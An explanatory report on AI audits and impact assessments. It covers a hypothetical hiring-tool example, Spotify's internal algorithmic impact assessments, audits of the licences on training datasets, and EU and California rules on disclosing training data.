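# AI audits and impact assessments: where they break down in practice, and proposals for public oversight

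## What AI audits and impact assessments are, and when they happen

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone to account. An impact assessment is a structured study of how a system may affect people, usually done before anyone uses it. Both are kinds of assurance, a term from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy.

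Audits and impact assessments both predate AI. Modern financial auditing dates from the nineteenth century, and US law has required environmental impact assessments since 1970. Legislators have since extended both ideas to software. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act requires risk management and documentation for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms. An industry has grown up around this work. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 500 firms offer AI assurance goods and services in the UK, about 80 of them specialists.

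### One hiring tool, three treatments

Suppose an employer wants software that reads CVs and cover letters and ranks the applicants. The firm that builds the software is the developer, and the employer, which uses it on people, is the deployer. The auditee is whichever of them is being examined.

An impact assessment would start before the purchase. The assessor would ask what problem the employer is trying to solve, whether AI suits it, and which applicants might lose out. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), guidance for employers from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes an illustrative case in which an employer consults potential applicants while assessing a tool that writes job descriptions. The applicants warn that non-inclusive wording could keep qualified people from applying, so the employer has a trained member of staff review every advert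 before it goes live.

Assessors also have to decide what counts as an impact. The research institute Data & Society treats impacts as measurable stand-ins for harms. In a hiring algorithm, for example, different error rates for men and women are an impact that stands in for the harm of being unfairly excluded from a job. A badly chosen impact can miss the harm altogether. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* gives the example of Facebook, which hired a consultancy in 2018 to assess the company's effects on human rights in Myanmar after more than half a million Rohingya had fled the country. The consultants interviewed about 60 people there and reported impacts on rights such as security and privacy, but the word "refugee" does not appear in their report.

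An audit of the ranking tool would examine how it affects applicants and compare the result with a standard. DSIT also describes a case in which a buyer asks the supplier of a CV-scoring system for evidence of a bias audit, which checks for unfair bias in the system's inputs or outputs. The audit covers sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and its results suggest that disabled and neurodivergent applicants may be at a disadvantage. The buyer goes ahead, but sends applicants who declare a disability to a manual review, and the supplier promises a new audit every six months. This remedy doesn't protect applicants who prefer not to declare a disability, because they are still scored by a tool with a known problem.

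A bias audit is one of several kinds of AI audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) distinguishes between technical audits of a system's inputs and outputs, compliance audits of whether a team completed the required steps, inspections by regulators, and sociotechnical audits of a system's effects on its wider setting. The ranking tool could pass a compliance audit of its paperwork but fail a technical audit of its rankings.

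Assurance includes all of this, along with performance tests and reports of the results to the employer, a regulator or an applicant.

Not everyone uses the words this way. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction between audits and assurance from business accounting. In their usage, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and is punitive. Assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, runs throughout development and aims at improvement, though they still count audits as a major element of it. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who also disagreed about the term. Several with a background in fields such as financial services wanted to reserve "audit" for a precise, regulated activity, while others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients. The broader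 usage has the practical advantage of allowing for audits at any stage, since some of the most useful ones happen before launch.

### What makes an audit more than a test

Another of DSIT's illustrative cases shows the difference. A supplier says its interview transcription tool is 97% accurate for native English speakers. The buyer's benchmark, taken from human transcription, is 90%. The supplier tests the tool on recordings of native and non-native speakers and finds it 95% accurate, and the buyer purchases it.

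That is a performance test, and it is a weak basis for the decision because the supplier ran it and the guidance gives only one figure for both groups combined. If non-native speakers contributed half the words and the 97% claim held for everyone else, the tool got 93% of the non-native speakers' words right. If they contributed only a fifth, it got 87% right, which is below the buyer's own benchmark.

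In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability. The target must be specific, and ideally a system in real use. A study of a hypothetical model that researchers trained themselves does not count, though a widely used open-source system can sometimes stand in for a commercial one.

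The expectation can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring that says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the ranking tool puts forward 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.70 and the tool falls short. The UK government sees a need for agreed standards because "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

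A system that meets its standard can still cause harm. Data & Society describe a "specification dilemma", in which a system can do damage either by failing or by working exactly as designed. For example, a ranking tool that accurately picks out people who resemble past recruits may satisfy its specification and still exclude everyone the employer used to overlook.

Birhane and colleagues use "independence" to mean operational distance from the engineers who built the system, so an in-house team can qualify if it is separate enough. Next, someone has to judge whether the gap between the system and the standard is acceptable or justified. An auditor who only reports a ratio of 0.70 leaves that judgment to the reader.

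Consequences are the hardest element to secure. Data & Society uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Under that definition, auditing itself voluntarily and keeping the results private does not make a company accountable to anyone, because the company is both actor and forum. Bovens's definition is stricter than Birhane and colleagues', which requires only that the auditor aim at accountability. Their review found that only some of the audit studies they examined led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that outcomes such as a recall, a redesign or a change of policy were fairly uncommon.

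When those elements are missing, calling a review an "audit" can help the seller more than the public. Audit washing means using a weak audit to make an inadequate system look sound. For example, the ranking tool's developer could commission an audit that covers sex but not disability, publish only the favourable findings, and advertise the product as independently audited, possibly without stating anything false.

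### Who does the work, and who pays

The usual labels for assessors describe their relationship to the organisation being audited. In first-party work, an organisation examines its own system. In second-party work, it hires an outsider, and in third-party work, the assessor has no contract with it. Groves and colleagues, who use these definitions, acknowledge that the line between the last two "may not be clear cut", and that people sometimes call both an "independent audit".

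The labels are also unstable across the literature. Suppose the ranking tool's developer hires and pays an outside firm to audit it. The name for that firm depends on whose definitions the reader follows:

| Source | Label for the hired firm | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Groves and colleagues | Second-party | A contract with the auditee |
| Data & Society | Second-party | Hired from outside, with access to the system's inner workings |
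| Birhane and colleagues | Internal auditor | Any contract with the auditee |
| Verma and colleagues | External auditor | Not the organisation's own audit team |
| Kim and colleagues | Third-party | Outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system |

"Third-party audit" on a product page may mean only that the auditors work for a different organization. Readers learn more from knowing who chose the auditors, who paid them and who controls publication of the findings.

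An auditor who depends on a client's payments has a reason to please that client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from consulting for it. The firm was checking work it had helped to design, and its internal incentives favoured keeping Enron satisfied. An AI auditor who helps a developer clean its data and then audits the result would have a similar conflict of interest.

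Removing the contract between an auditor and a developer does not entirely remove the auditor's dependence. Brundage and colleagues write about the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers decide which outside evaluators get access and on what terms. An evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, even if the developer isn't paying. An insurer or a regulator could pay the auditor instead, and the audited company would then lose the influence that comes from paying. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats independence as a matter of degree. Its example is Article 43 of the EU AI Act, which provides for either the developer's own internal control or an assessment by an officially designated outside body, but doesn't specify how independent the evidence has to be.

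In-house assessors know the system best, but outsiders tend not to believe them, partly because organisations rarely share the results, as Verma and colleagues note. Auditors with no contract are more independent, but they struggle to get information and, according to Birhane and colleagues, risk retaliation from the company once they publish.

### The five stages of a product's life

An AI product goes through planning, data collection, model building and testing, deployment, and use. Impact assessments tend to come early, and audits usually come after a system is in use, though either can happen at other points. The timing matters because each stage rules out some later choices. Kim and colleagues make the general point that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix early.

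At the planning stage, an assessor can still ask whether the employer needs a ranking at all, or whether clearer job adverts would solve the problem. The assessor can also ask who could suffer from a wrong ranking and whether anyone has talked to them. Once a team has a budget and a deadline, dropping the project means writing off money and work, so the assessor can realistically only propose changes to the design.

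During data collection, the assessor can check where the CVs came from, whom they represent, and whether the people who wrote them agreed to this use. If nobody recorded which applicants had a disability, that gap is very hard to fill later, and an auditor can't properly measure how the tool treats disabled people in that data. Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documenting their data as time-consuming and optional.

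Measurements such as error rates by group, or accuracy against the supplier's claims, are taken while the model is being built and tested. The developer can still adjust the model or hold it back at this stage, but fixing a fault that comes from the data generally means retraining the model. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* that audit standards should cover data, model and deployment. That scope is wider than that of many audits, but it starts after the decision to build.

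At deployment, attention shifts to how the employer uses the tool. An assessor can examine the cut-off score, the training of the staff who read the rankings, what the employer tells applicants about the tool, and whether applicants have another way to apply. All of these are easy to change before launch, when they have not yet affected decisions about real people.

Once the tool is in use, an assessor can see how it affects actual applicants, provided the employer keeps the records. The employer may then correct the tool, but nobody can undo past decisions that gave jobs to other people months ago. Verma and colleagues warn that audits held only after deployment can delay remedies while the harm spreads. Even a sound finding becomes outdated, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues say that conclusions about frontier models can become misleading within days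 or weeks.

DSIT divides the work of an employer that buys an AI tool into four phases, from before procurement to live operation. By the time the employer starts planning, the developer has often finished collecting data and building the model. The employer cannot collect the data again, but it can ask for the developer's impact assessment, test results and a breakdown of the training data, and can refuse to buy without them.

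### How anyone knows what audits deliver

Much of what outsiders know about AI audits and impact assessments comes from interviews with people who build, assess or audit AI systems for a living. Interviews reveal disagreements and compromises that never reach a published report. But the samples are small (15 people in Groves and colleagues' study), and interviewees who sell assurance have a stake in how it is perceived. Surveys reach more people, but they only record what respondents say they do or want, and those who respond may care more about the subject than those who don't.

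Researchers also collect and compare published audits. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, mainly from computing conferences, along with examples from journalism, law firms, government and other fields. They left out general science journals such as *Nature*, as well as economics and sociology venues, and for the most common search terms they read only the first 500 results in one large library. Commercial audits are a bigger gap, because contracts often limit what hired evaluators may disclose, so much less of their work is public than academic work.

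Government auditors sometimes examine how well an agency enforces an audit law. They can read complaints and case files that researchers seldom see, so their findings about what the agency did are unusually reliable. But each of these audits covers one agency and one law, and provides little information about companies that never came to the agency's attention.

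## Planning inside a company: 107 impact assessments at an audio-streaming service

Companies seldom publish their impact assessments, so one of the fullest accounts of how these assessments work comes from a company that studied its own. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analyses 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming service and draws on interviews with eight of its staff. The article, published in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, doesn't name the company, but the author notes show that it is Spotify, where three of the five authors work or used to work. Spotify also supported the research. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the assessments contain trade secrets and sensitive technical details.

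### How an assessment ran

In 2021 Spotify wrote a central set of requirements for teams that build algorithmic systems. It trained staff who worked on recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions, and gave each product team a trained representative. The representative helped a product manager, engineer or team leader fill in a form with more than two dozen questions. Representatives also reviewed the answers and turned them into roadmaps for future work on the product.

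Some questions were factual, such as what the system was for and which other systems it depended on. For the harder ones, teams had to say whether they had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or for "creators" (musicians and podcasters) and, if not, which tests they needed and when they would run them. They also had to describe a realistic worst case and name anything that stopped them from testing. They could add what they would want from an outside auditor.

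Spotify's 2022 blog post *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* compares the assessments to maps that show where to look more closely. Nobody inspected code or tested a model's outputs as part of them. Many of the systems were already running, so the planning was mostly for the next round of changes. Teams asked to get help earlier in a product's life, when they could still design around a problem.

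Spotify credits the programme with five results: projects that improved recommendations and search, better data for tracking the platform's impact, less unnecessary use of data, extra safeguards against promoting content by accident, and help in dealing with dangerous or deceptive material. Ashar and colleagues give almost the same list two years later. Neither account includes the number of systems that changed, or an example of a product that the company dropped or delayed because of an assessment, so readers cannot judge how much the programme achieved.

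### The harms that teams worried about

Spotify trained its teams to distinguish harms of allocation from harms of representation, as the researcher Kate Crawford did in 2017. A longer list by Shelby and colleagues (2023) adds three categories. The table compares that list with what the teams wrote.

| Type of harm | Example from the Spotify assessments |
|---|---|
| Allocation: unfair distribution of opportunities or resources | Artists with too few tracks get no automatic compilation of their work |
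| Representation: demeaning or distorted portrayal of a group | Listeners see little content in their own language |
| Quality of service: worse performance for some groups | Listeners in new markets may get less relevant recommendations |
| Interpersonal: damage to relationships between people | No separate category reported |
| Social system: large-scale effects on society | No separate category reported |

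Many of the worries were about money and visibility. If a system favours artists who are already popular, newcomers struggle to find an audience and fewer musicians make a living. Teams also worried that the system might wrongly refuse subscribers' payments, and that new features might reach owners of expensive phones first. Some concerns were too specific for any general list, such as the system associating an artist with musicians from a genre the artist doesn't identify with.

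Ashar and colleagues also review literature on misinformation and damage to democratic norms, but these hardly appear among the harms they report from the assessments. The assessments included a question about how errors might affect society. But Crawford's two categories don't draw attention to such effects, and teams may have reported the kinds of harm they had learned to look for.

Who fills in the form also matters. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. One, a 2022 survey, found that practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public was more inclined to put safety and privacy first. Spotify's process did not directly involve people who might be harmed, which Ashar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

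### Where the work got stuck

Ashar and colleagues sort the teams' difficulties into three groups: technical and methods, infrastructure and operations, and resourcing and prioritisation. They don't report how many teams had each difficulty, so readers can't tell which ones were common.

The technical difficulties were mostly about measurement. Teams didn't know how to test their models for fairness. When a model performed poorly in one part of the world, they couldn't easily tell whether a lack of data from that region was the cause. Some systems assemble content within 100 milliseconds of a listener's request, which limits the analysis that can run. Long-term effects were even harder to measure. The form included a question about the threshold at which a team would correct an unequal outcome, but teams had no such thresholds and asked for guidance on what was acceptable.

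Teams had trouble with infrastructure because they did not fully control their own products. After reorganisations, some had inherited old systems that nobody on the team understood well. Others lacked the data they needed for a test, or doubted its quality. Responsibility was also unclear where one system fed another. Suppose a playlist leaves out certain artists because another team's software has mislabelled their genre. The playlist team can record the fault in its assessment, but the other team has to fit the repair around its own deadlines.

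Even when a team could fix a problem itself, it often lacked the time or the engineers. Teams struggled to prioritise work identified in an assessment over other commitments, especially before the company had made that work an organisation-wide priority. Interviewees who felt they had to do assessments because it was "the right thing to do" were not always motivated, particularly if the process looked like overhead. Specific, achievable tasks and recognition from managers helped. Ashar and colleagues recommend including this work in employees' goals and performance reviews.

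Product managers elsewhere describe similar pressures. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management roles who use generative AI. About 77% said uncertainty about what responsible use looks like was a challenge, 46% lacked resources or tools, 39% lacked training and 37% lacked incentives. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, which one person can often do alone, but only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, which usually takes a team and a budget.

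Smith and colleagues also interviewed 25 product managers. One said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff", and another trusted that colleagues had already checked whether a tool was responsible. In the survey, respondents who reported committed leadership had roughly two to four times the odds of adopting each of eight responsible practices. Clear incentives had a statistically significant link to auditing and bias testing, but not to privacy precautions. These are self-reports from a single Google-funded survey, so they can't show that better leadership would cause more auditing. They are consistent with the Spotify interviews, in which staff could see what needed doing but had little incentive to do it.

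Lack of training is even better documented. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found that people responsible for this kind of work often lacked the expertise for it. The review also found that since 2023, more companies have made fairness testing routine, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Spotify had finished more than a hundred assessments by 2022, so its teams may have had less support than teams at a similar company would have today.

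### How other companies do it

Spotify is a large company that builds many of its own systems, and its teams worried mainly about recommendations. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, is broader. It draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies in sectors such as software, travel and finance. The companies took part anonymously and Berrick mostly writes of "many" or "some" of them, so the report is better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

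The companies start assessments for reasons such as a legal requirement, a new product or a new use for an existing one. Many assess the same system several times. The first assessment may decide whether a team can build the product, and others follow during development, around launch and after any major change. To save work, some companies use one assessment for several similar uses of AI, but they have little guidance on how similar the uses must be. For example, an employer could reasonably assess two CV-ranking tools together, but might miss something important if it included a tool that scores video interviews in the same assessment.

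A legal duty to assess risks doesn't guarantee a consistent method. EU law has required assessments of high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries and found that few followed an established method. Interviewees thought the process neglected the interests of the people whose data was involved, and they worried that more assessments would wear staff out.

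Companies that buy AI depend on suppliers for information, a problem that was less prominent at Spotify. Berrick found that many struggle to learn how a supplier trained its model or what risks the supplier found. Suppliers may refuse to answer for commercial reasons, or the salesperson who takes the call may not understand the question. A vendor that builds on another company's model may never have received the information itself. Some buyers press for more information by citing legal obligations or the supplier's reputation. Buyers may ask well-known suppliers fewer questions, although a famous name doesn't show that a model suits a particular use.

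Some companies place each proposed use in a grid of risks and benefits, and send the riskiest to a committee or senior managers. A common formula multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity, which can hide important differences. If each is scored from one to three, a chatbot that often gives slightly wrong answers (3 × 1) scores the same as one that rarely gives dangerous answers (1 × 3). Likelihood is also hard to estimate for a general-purpose model that people can use in many ways.

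The company then compares the risk with its "risk appetite", the amount of risk it will accept. One company told Berrick that it would tolerate no cybersecurity risk but would accept some risk in lending to teenagers. Companies set these limits themselves, even though much of the harm may fall on other people. Many also use assessments to protect themselves, for instance against leaks of their intellectual property. When a risk manager advises that a use is very risky, leaders under pressure to launch may respond by asking for ways to manage the risk, so the assessment starts from the assumption that the project will go ahead.

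After adding a safeguard, companies may test the system again, calculate a new risk score or interview people who know it. Berrick found that they often can't tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A chatbot may produce far fewer stereotypes in a test after a fix, but users may write to it in ways the testers never tried. Some risks have no agreed measure. Spotify's teams also had trouble with thresholds for acceptable risk, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to music or to one company's management.

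### A template for the report

One response is to give teams a better form. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, developed one with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They based it on the EU AI Act, a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

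The template went through five versions. Early reviewers couldn't tell from it who would use the system or how anyone would evaluate it after launch, so the researchers added both. A compliance expert said her teams found it "too complicated" to list risks separately for organisations, individuals, groups and society. The researchers instead grouped risks by whether they came from the technology, people's interaction with it, or its wider effects. The final template has five sections, on the system and its uses, risks, mitigations, benefits, and governance. A list of 32 short prompts, such as "Ensure team diversity", helps teams gather the information.

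To test it, the researchers produced a report on an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings to improve those meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts rated this report and a simpler one about the same app. They found the new report more complete and broader in scope. It scored only slightly better on suitability for different AI systems, and both scored well on ease of use. One practitioner said the report had enough detail to convince them that the app was high-risk.

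The study shows that a small group preferred reading one finished report to another. Two of the app's developers supplied the information and the researchers wrote it up, so the participants did not fill in the template themselves. The study therefore can't show whether a busy team would complete the template well, find more harms with it or change a product as a result. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the simpler report left out benefits.

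More than half of the raters may also have been judging their own work. Bogucka and colleagues describe these eight practitioners as new participants, but their published age, gender, education, expertise and experience exactly match those of the first eight people who helped design the template. This may be a mistake in the table.

### Tools that change, and records that outsiders can check

Ashar and colleagues argue that an assessment should change in response to the people who use it, rather than be a checklist or an exhaustive record of what could go wrong. Their reason is that staff start to resist an assessment, and the people who run it, when they can't see what difference it makes. Academic categories of harm often seemed too vague to prompt action at Spotify, even after training, and people who knew the products noticed problems that the categories didn't describe. Staff can't add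 what they learn to a fixed form. Several studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues raise a related concern, that documentation can become a compliance exercise in which nobody reflects on the product.

But a company can also change a flexible assessment to suit itself. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that internal reviews rely on a limited set of legal requirements and on principles the company chose, and can leave out the concerns of affected communities. Impact assessments are especially hard to check because, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out, they have open-ended results, such as a ranked list of risks. Spotify wrote the questions, its product teams identified which systems were high priority, and its staff reviewed the answers. If next year's assessments listed half as many harms, an outsider couldn't tell whether the products had improved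 or the questions had become easier.

Confidentiality may make staff more candid, because only colleagues will read their answers. Bogucka and colleagues warn that people who are afraid to report bad effects can understate problems. But a company could keep individual answers private and still publish how many systems it assessed, how many problems it found and fixed, and how the questions had changed since the previous year. An outside auditor could check those figures against a sample of the files. Spotify's teams were interested in working with outside experts, and Ashar and colleagues accept that second- and third-party assessments could complement the company's own.

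Even with better records, the company would still decide what to examine. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that accountability depends on a public that can take part alongside industry and government.

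## Data collection: tracing where training data came from

Outsiders can't check Spotify's assessments, but they have been able to check some of the data that goes into AI models. Many developers train models partly on public datasets, and anyone can look up who made these datasets, where the material came from and what the licences allow. In a licence, the owner states how others may use a work. Some licences permit any use, while others rule out commercial products.

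The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has traced the origins of thousands of datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the group's first audit, which covered 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a general language model to follow instructions or do particular tasks.

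### How the auditors traced a dataset

People often copy and repackage datasets. For example, a university lab publishes a dataset, someone uploads a copy to a hosting site, and another team bundles that copy with hundreds of other datasets. Information can be lost at each step, so the auditors traced the data from the bundle back to the original.

1. They collected every licence that anyone had reported for the dataset on the hosting sites GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, in the research paper, and in the collection itself.
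2. They looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had given to the data. A licence for the accompanying software did not count.
3. They recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if they found none.
4. They noted whether the licence allowed commercial use, required credit to the creators, or required adapted versions to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.
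5. They added the creators, the original sources, the date and the number of downloads, because companies also consider these when deciding whether a dataset is too risky to use.

Volunteers scanned about 500 academic papers by hand to find the original sources. The results show the licences that creators stated, and a court might not enforce all of them. Mahari and colleagues also had to assume that whoever compiled a dataset had the right to license it, which is doubtful for some text taken from the web.

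### Missing and wrong labels

The hosting sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, depending on the site. When the auditors searched for licences themselves, they failed to find one for only 30%. Most of the datasets that the sites listed without a licence therefore had one.

Mahari and colleagues also report error rates of more than 50%, but this figure depends on whether a missing label counts as an error. If it does, the sites' licence categories differed from the auditors' for 57% of datasets on GitHub, 65% on Hugging Face and 46% on Papers with Code. Among datasets that had a label, the published counts give error rates of 33% on GitHub, 54% on Hugging Face and 14% on Papers with Code. Over half of the Hugging Face errors were labels on datasets for which the auditors could find no licence. Mahari and colleagues say a common cause of errors is that contributors mistake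 the licence for a project's software for a licence to its data.

### When the licence is right and the source is restricted

The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), examined 3,916 datasets and checked the terms of their original sources as well as the datasets' licences. The sources included websites and AI models, because developers increasingly train on text generated by other models.

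| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets examined | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Content under a dataset licence that rules out commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content with a restricted source but a permissive or missing dataset licence | 79% | 55% | 65% |

A developer who checked only the dataset's own licence would therefore miss most of the restrictions. Many of the restrictions on text come from the terms of OpenAI and other companies, which forbid customers to use model output to build competing models. Lawyers dispute whether such terms bind people who did not generate the text. A dataset also counts as restricted if any of its sources is, so the restricted share of individual texts or clips could be lower.

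About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to collect videos automatically. The ban applies even if the uploader chose a permissive licence.

Consent is harder to trace than a licence. An uploader's permission doesn't show that the other people in a video consented. EU data protection law requires organisations to tell people, when collecting their data, what it will be used for, so an auditor could ask a developer for that notice and any record of consent. Neither audit by the Data Provenance Initiative attempted this.

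### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose a university lab collects cover letters from volunteers for research on job applications. It publishes the letters under a licence that rules out commercial use, and releases its software under one that allows any use. Somebody uploads a copy of the letters to Hugging Face and enters the software licence by mistake. Another team bundles this copy with 200 other datasets and keeps the wrong licence. The developer of a CV-ranking tool then filters the bundle for datasets it can use commercially, and the results include the cover letters. It trains its model on them and sells the tool to an employer.

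An auditor could catch the mistake at the upload or the bundling by comparing the label with the lab's paper. The last easy opportunity comes just before training, when the auditor can ask the developer for a list of its datasets, trace the cover letters back to the paper and find the restriction. The developer can then drop the letters or ask the lab for permission, though the lab would have to check what it had promised the volunteers.

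An audit at deployment that examines only the finished tool would come too late. The auditor can measure how the tool ranks applicants, but the rankings don't show how the training data was licensed. If the model also writes text, the auditor could try to make it repeat one of the letters. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain why this is unreliable. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and the same text may have reached the model from another source. A model can also produce, word for word, a passage that was never in its training data. Even an exact match would not show what permission the developer had. With the developer's training records, an auditor could still trace the letters at this stage, but the developer could no longer simply drop them.

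Dataset labels often omit restrictions on commercial use. The first audit classed 352 datasets as non-commercial, but Hugging Face listed 113 of them as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 152, so the restriction was missing for three quarters of them. Mahari and colleagues also cite WizardCoder, a model whose makers licensed it for commercial use after training it on OpenAI output that came with commercial restrictions. These audits can't show how often restricted data ends up in products, because that would require knowing what companies trained on.

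### What outsiders cannot inspect

The Data Provenance Initiative could trace only datasets that it could find and open, and it chose popular ones. Its text audits covered fine-tuning data, not the much larger body of text that developers use to pretrain models.

When a developer doesn't name its datasets, an auditor has no starting point for tracing the data. The auditor also can't see purchased data, conversations with users, contracts with suppliers or how much data labelers are paid. Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. If a developer lies about these things, auditors may find out only when a worker, supplier or customer complains.

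Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, which would let an auditor check different things:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | Which kinds of data the developer reports using | Whether the description is true |
| Yes-or-no answers about a particular work | Whether a given book or web page is in the data | Whether the answers are correct, and whether the data includes a paraphrase |
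| A sample | What the data looks like and, if the sample is large and random, whom it represents | Anything outside the sample |
| The entire dataset | Its contents in full | Whether the developer used other data as well |

### What disclosure rules give an auditor

The main disclosure rules in the EU and California require only a written description of training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for this summary. The six-page template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers can give less detail about licensed data, so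 an auditor who wants to verify licences gets little information.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found four public summaries of training content by 20 January 2026, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the open project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major developers had released updated models by then. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements.

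Blankvoort and colleagues graded the summaries on up to 242 points. The Swiss summary scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not claim to follow it scored 33% and 25% on the same measures. In reply to a question about training data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grades measure document quality, and a high grade doesn't mean that an auditor learns much. Bria AI's summary earned 95% for usefulness while reporting only licensed data, about which the template has few questions.

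The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Revera's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues made their count six months before enforcement began, so it can't show how many developers comply now.

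California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Developers need to publish only a "high-level summary" of their training data and do not have to list individual works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. The law does not define "high-level summary", according to *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025).

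OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published documents under California's law. Shen and colleagues found OpenAI's short and general. Google covered services from advertising to YouTube in one brief statement, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic, but Shen and colleagues judged none of the documents specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. The three companies had met California's deadline in some form, but Blankvoort and colleagues could find no EU summary from any of them. California's looser format may have made publishing there easier, although its deadline also came before EU enforcement.

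Neither rule gives the public a way to check that a summary is true. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to food labels in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up on random sampling. Food inspectors could at least buy a product and test it in a laboratory, but an auditor who has only the finished model has no equivalent test for where its data came from.

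### Why developers withhold data, and what might change that

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block California's law. According to Popular AI, the company argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect, and that the state is forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) reports the judge's view that xAI had not shown that the law would affect any trade secrets. As Loring (2026) stresses, this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still had to publish.

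Trade secrecy is a weak argument against publishing a page of general descriptions, which xAI itself has done. It is a stronger argument against handing over a full list of datasets or the data itself. Privacy is also a stronger argument against full publication than against a summary, because a training set may contain personal information that publication would spread further.

Legal exposure may be the hardest obstacle. Content creators have sued OpenAI and Nvidia over training on YouTube videos, and a detailed summary could give other claimants evidence. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while a copyright or privacy case could cost far more.

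Auditors could be allowed to inspect training data in confidence. There is a precedent in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a US court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. Confidential access would protect trade secrets and personal information better than publishing the data. It would do less to reduce developers' legal risk, because an auditor who found unlicensed books would create a record that a court might later demand. Auditors would also have to search for more than exact wording, or they would miss translations and paraphrases.

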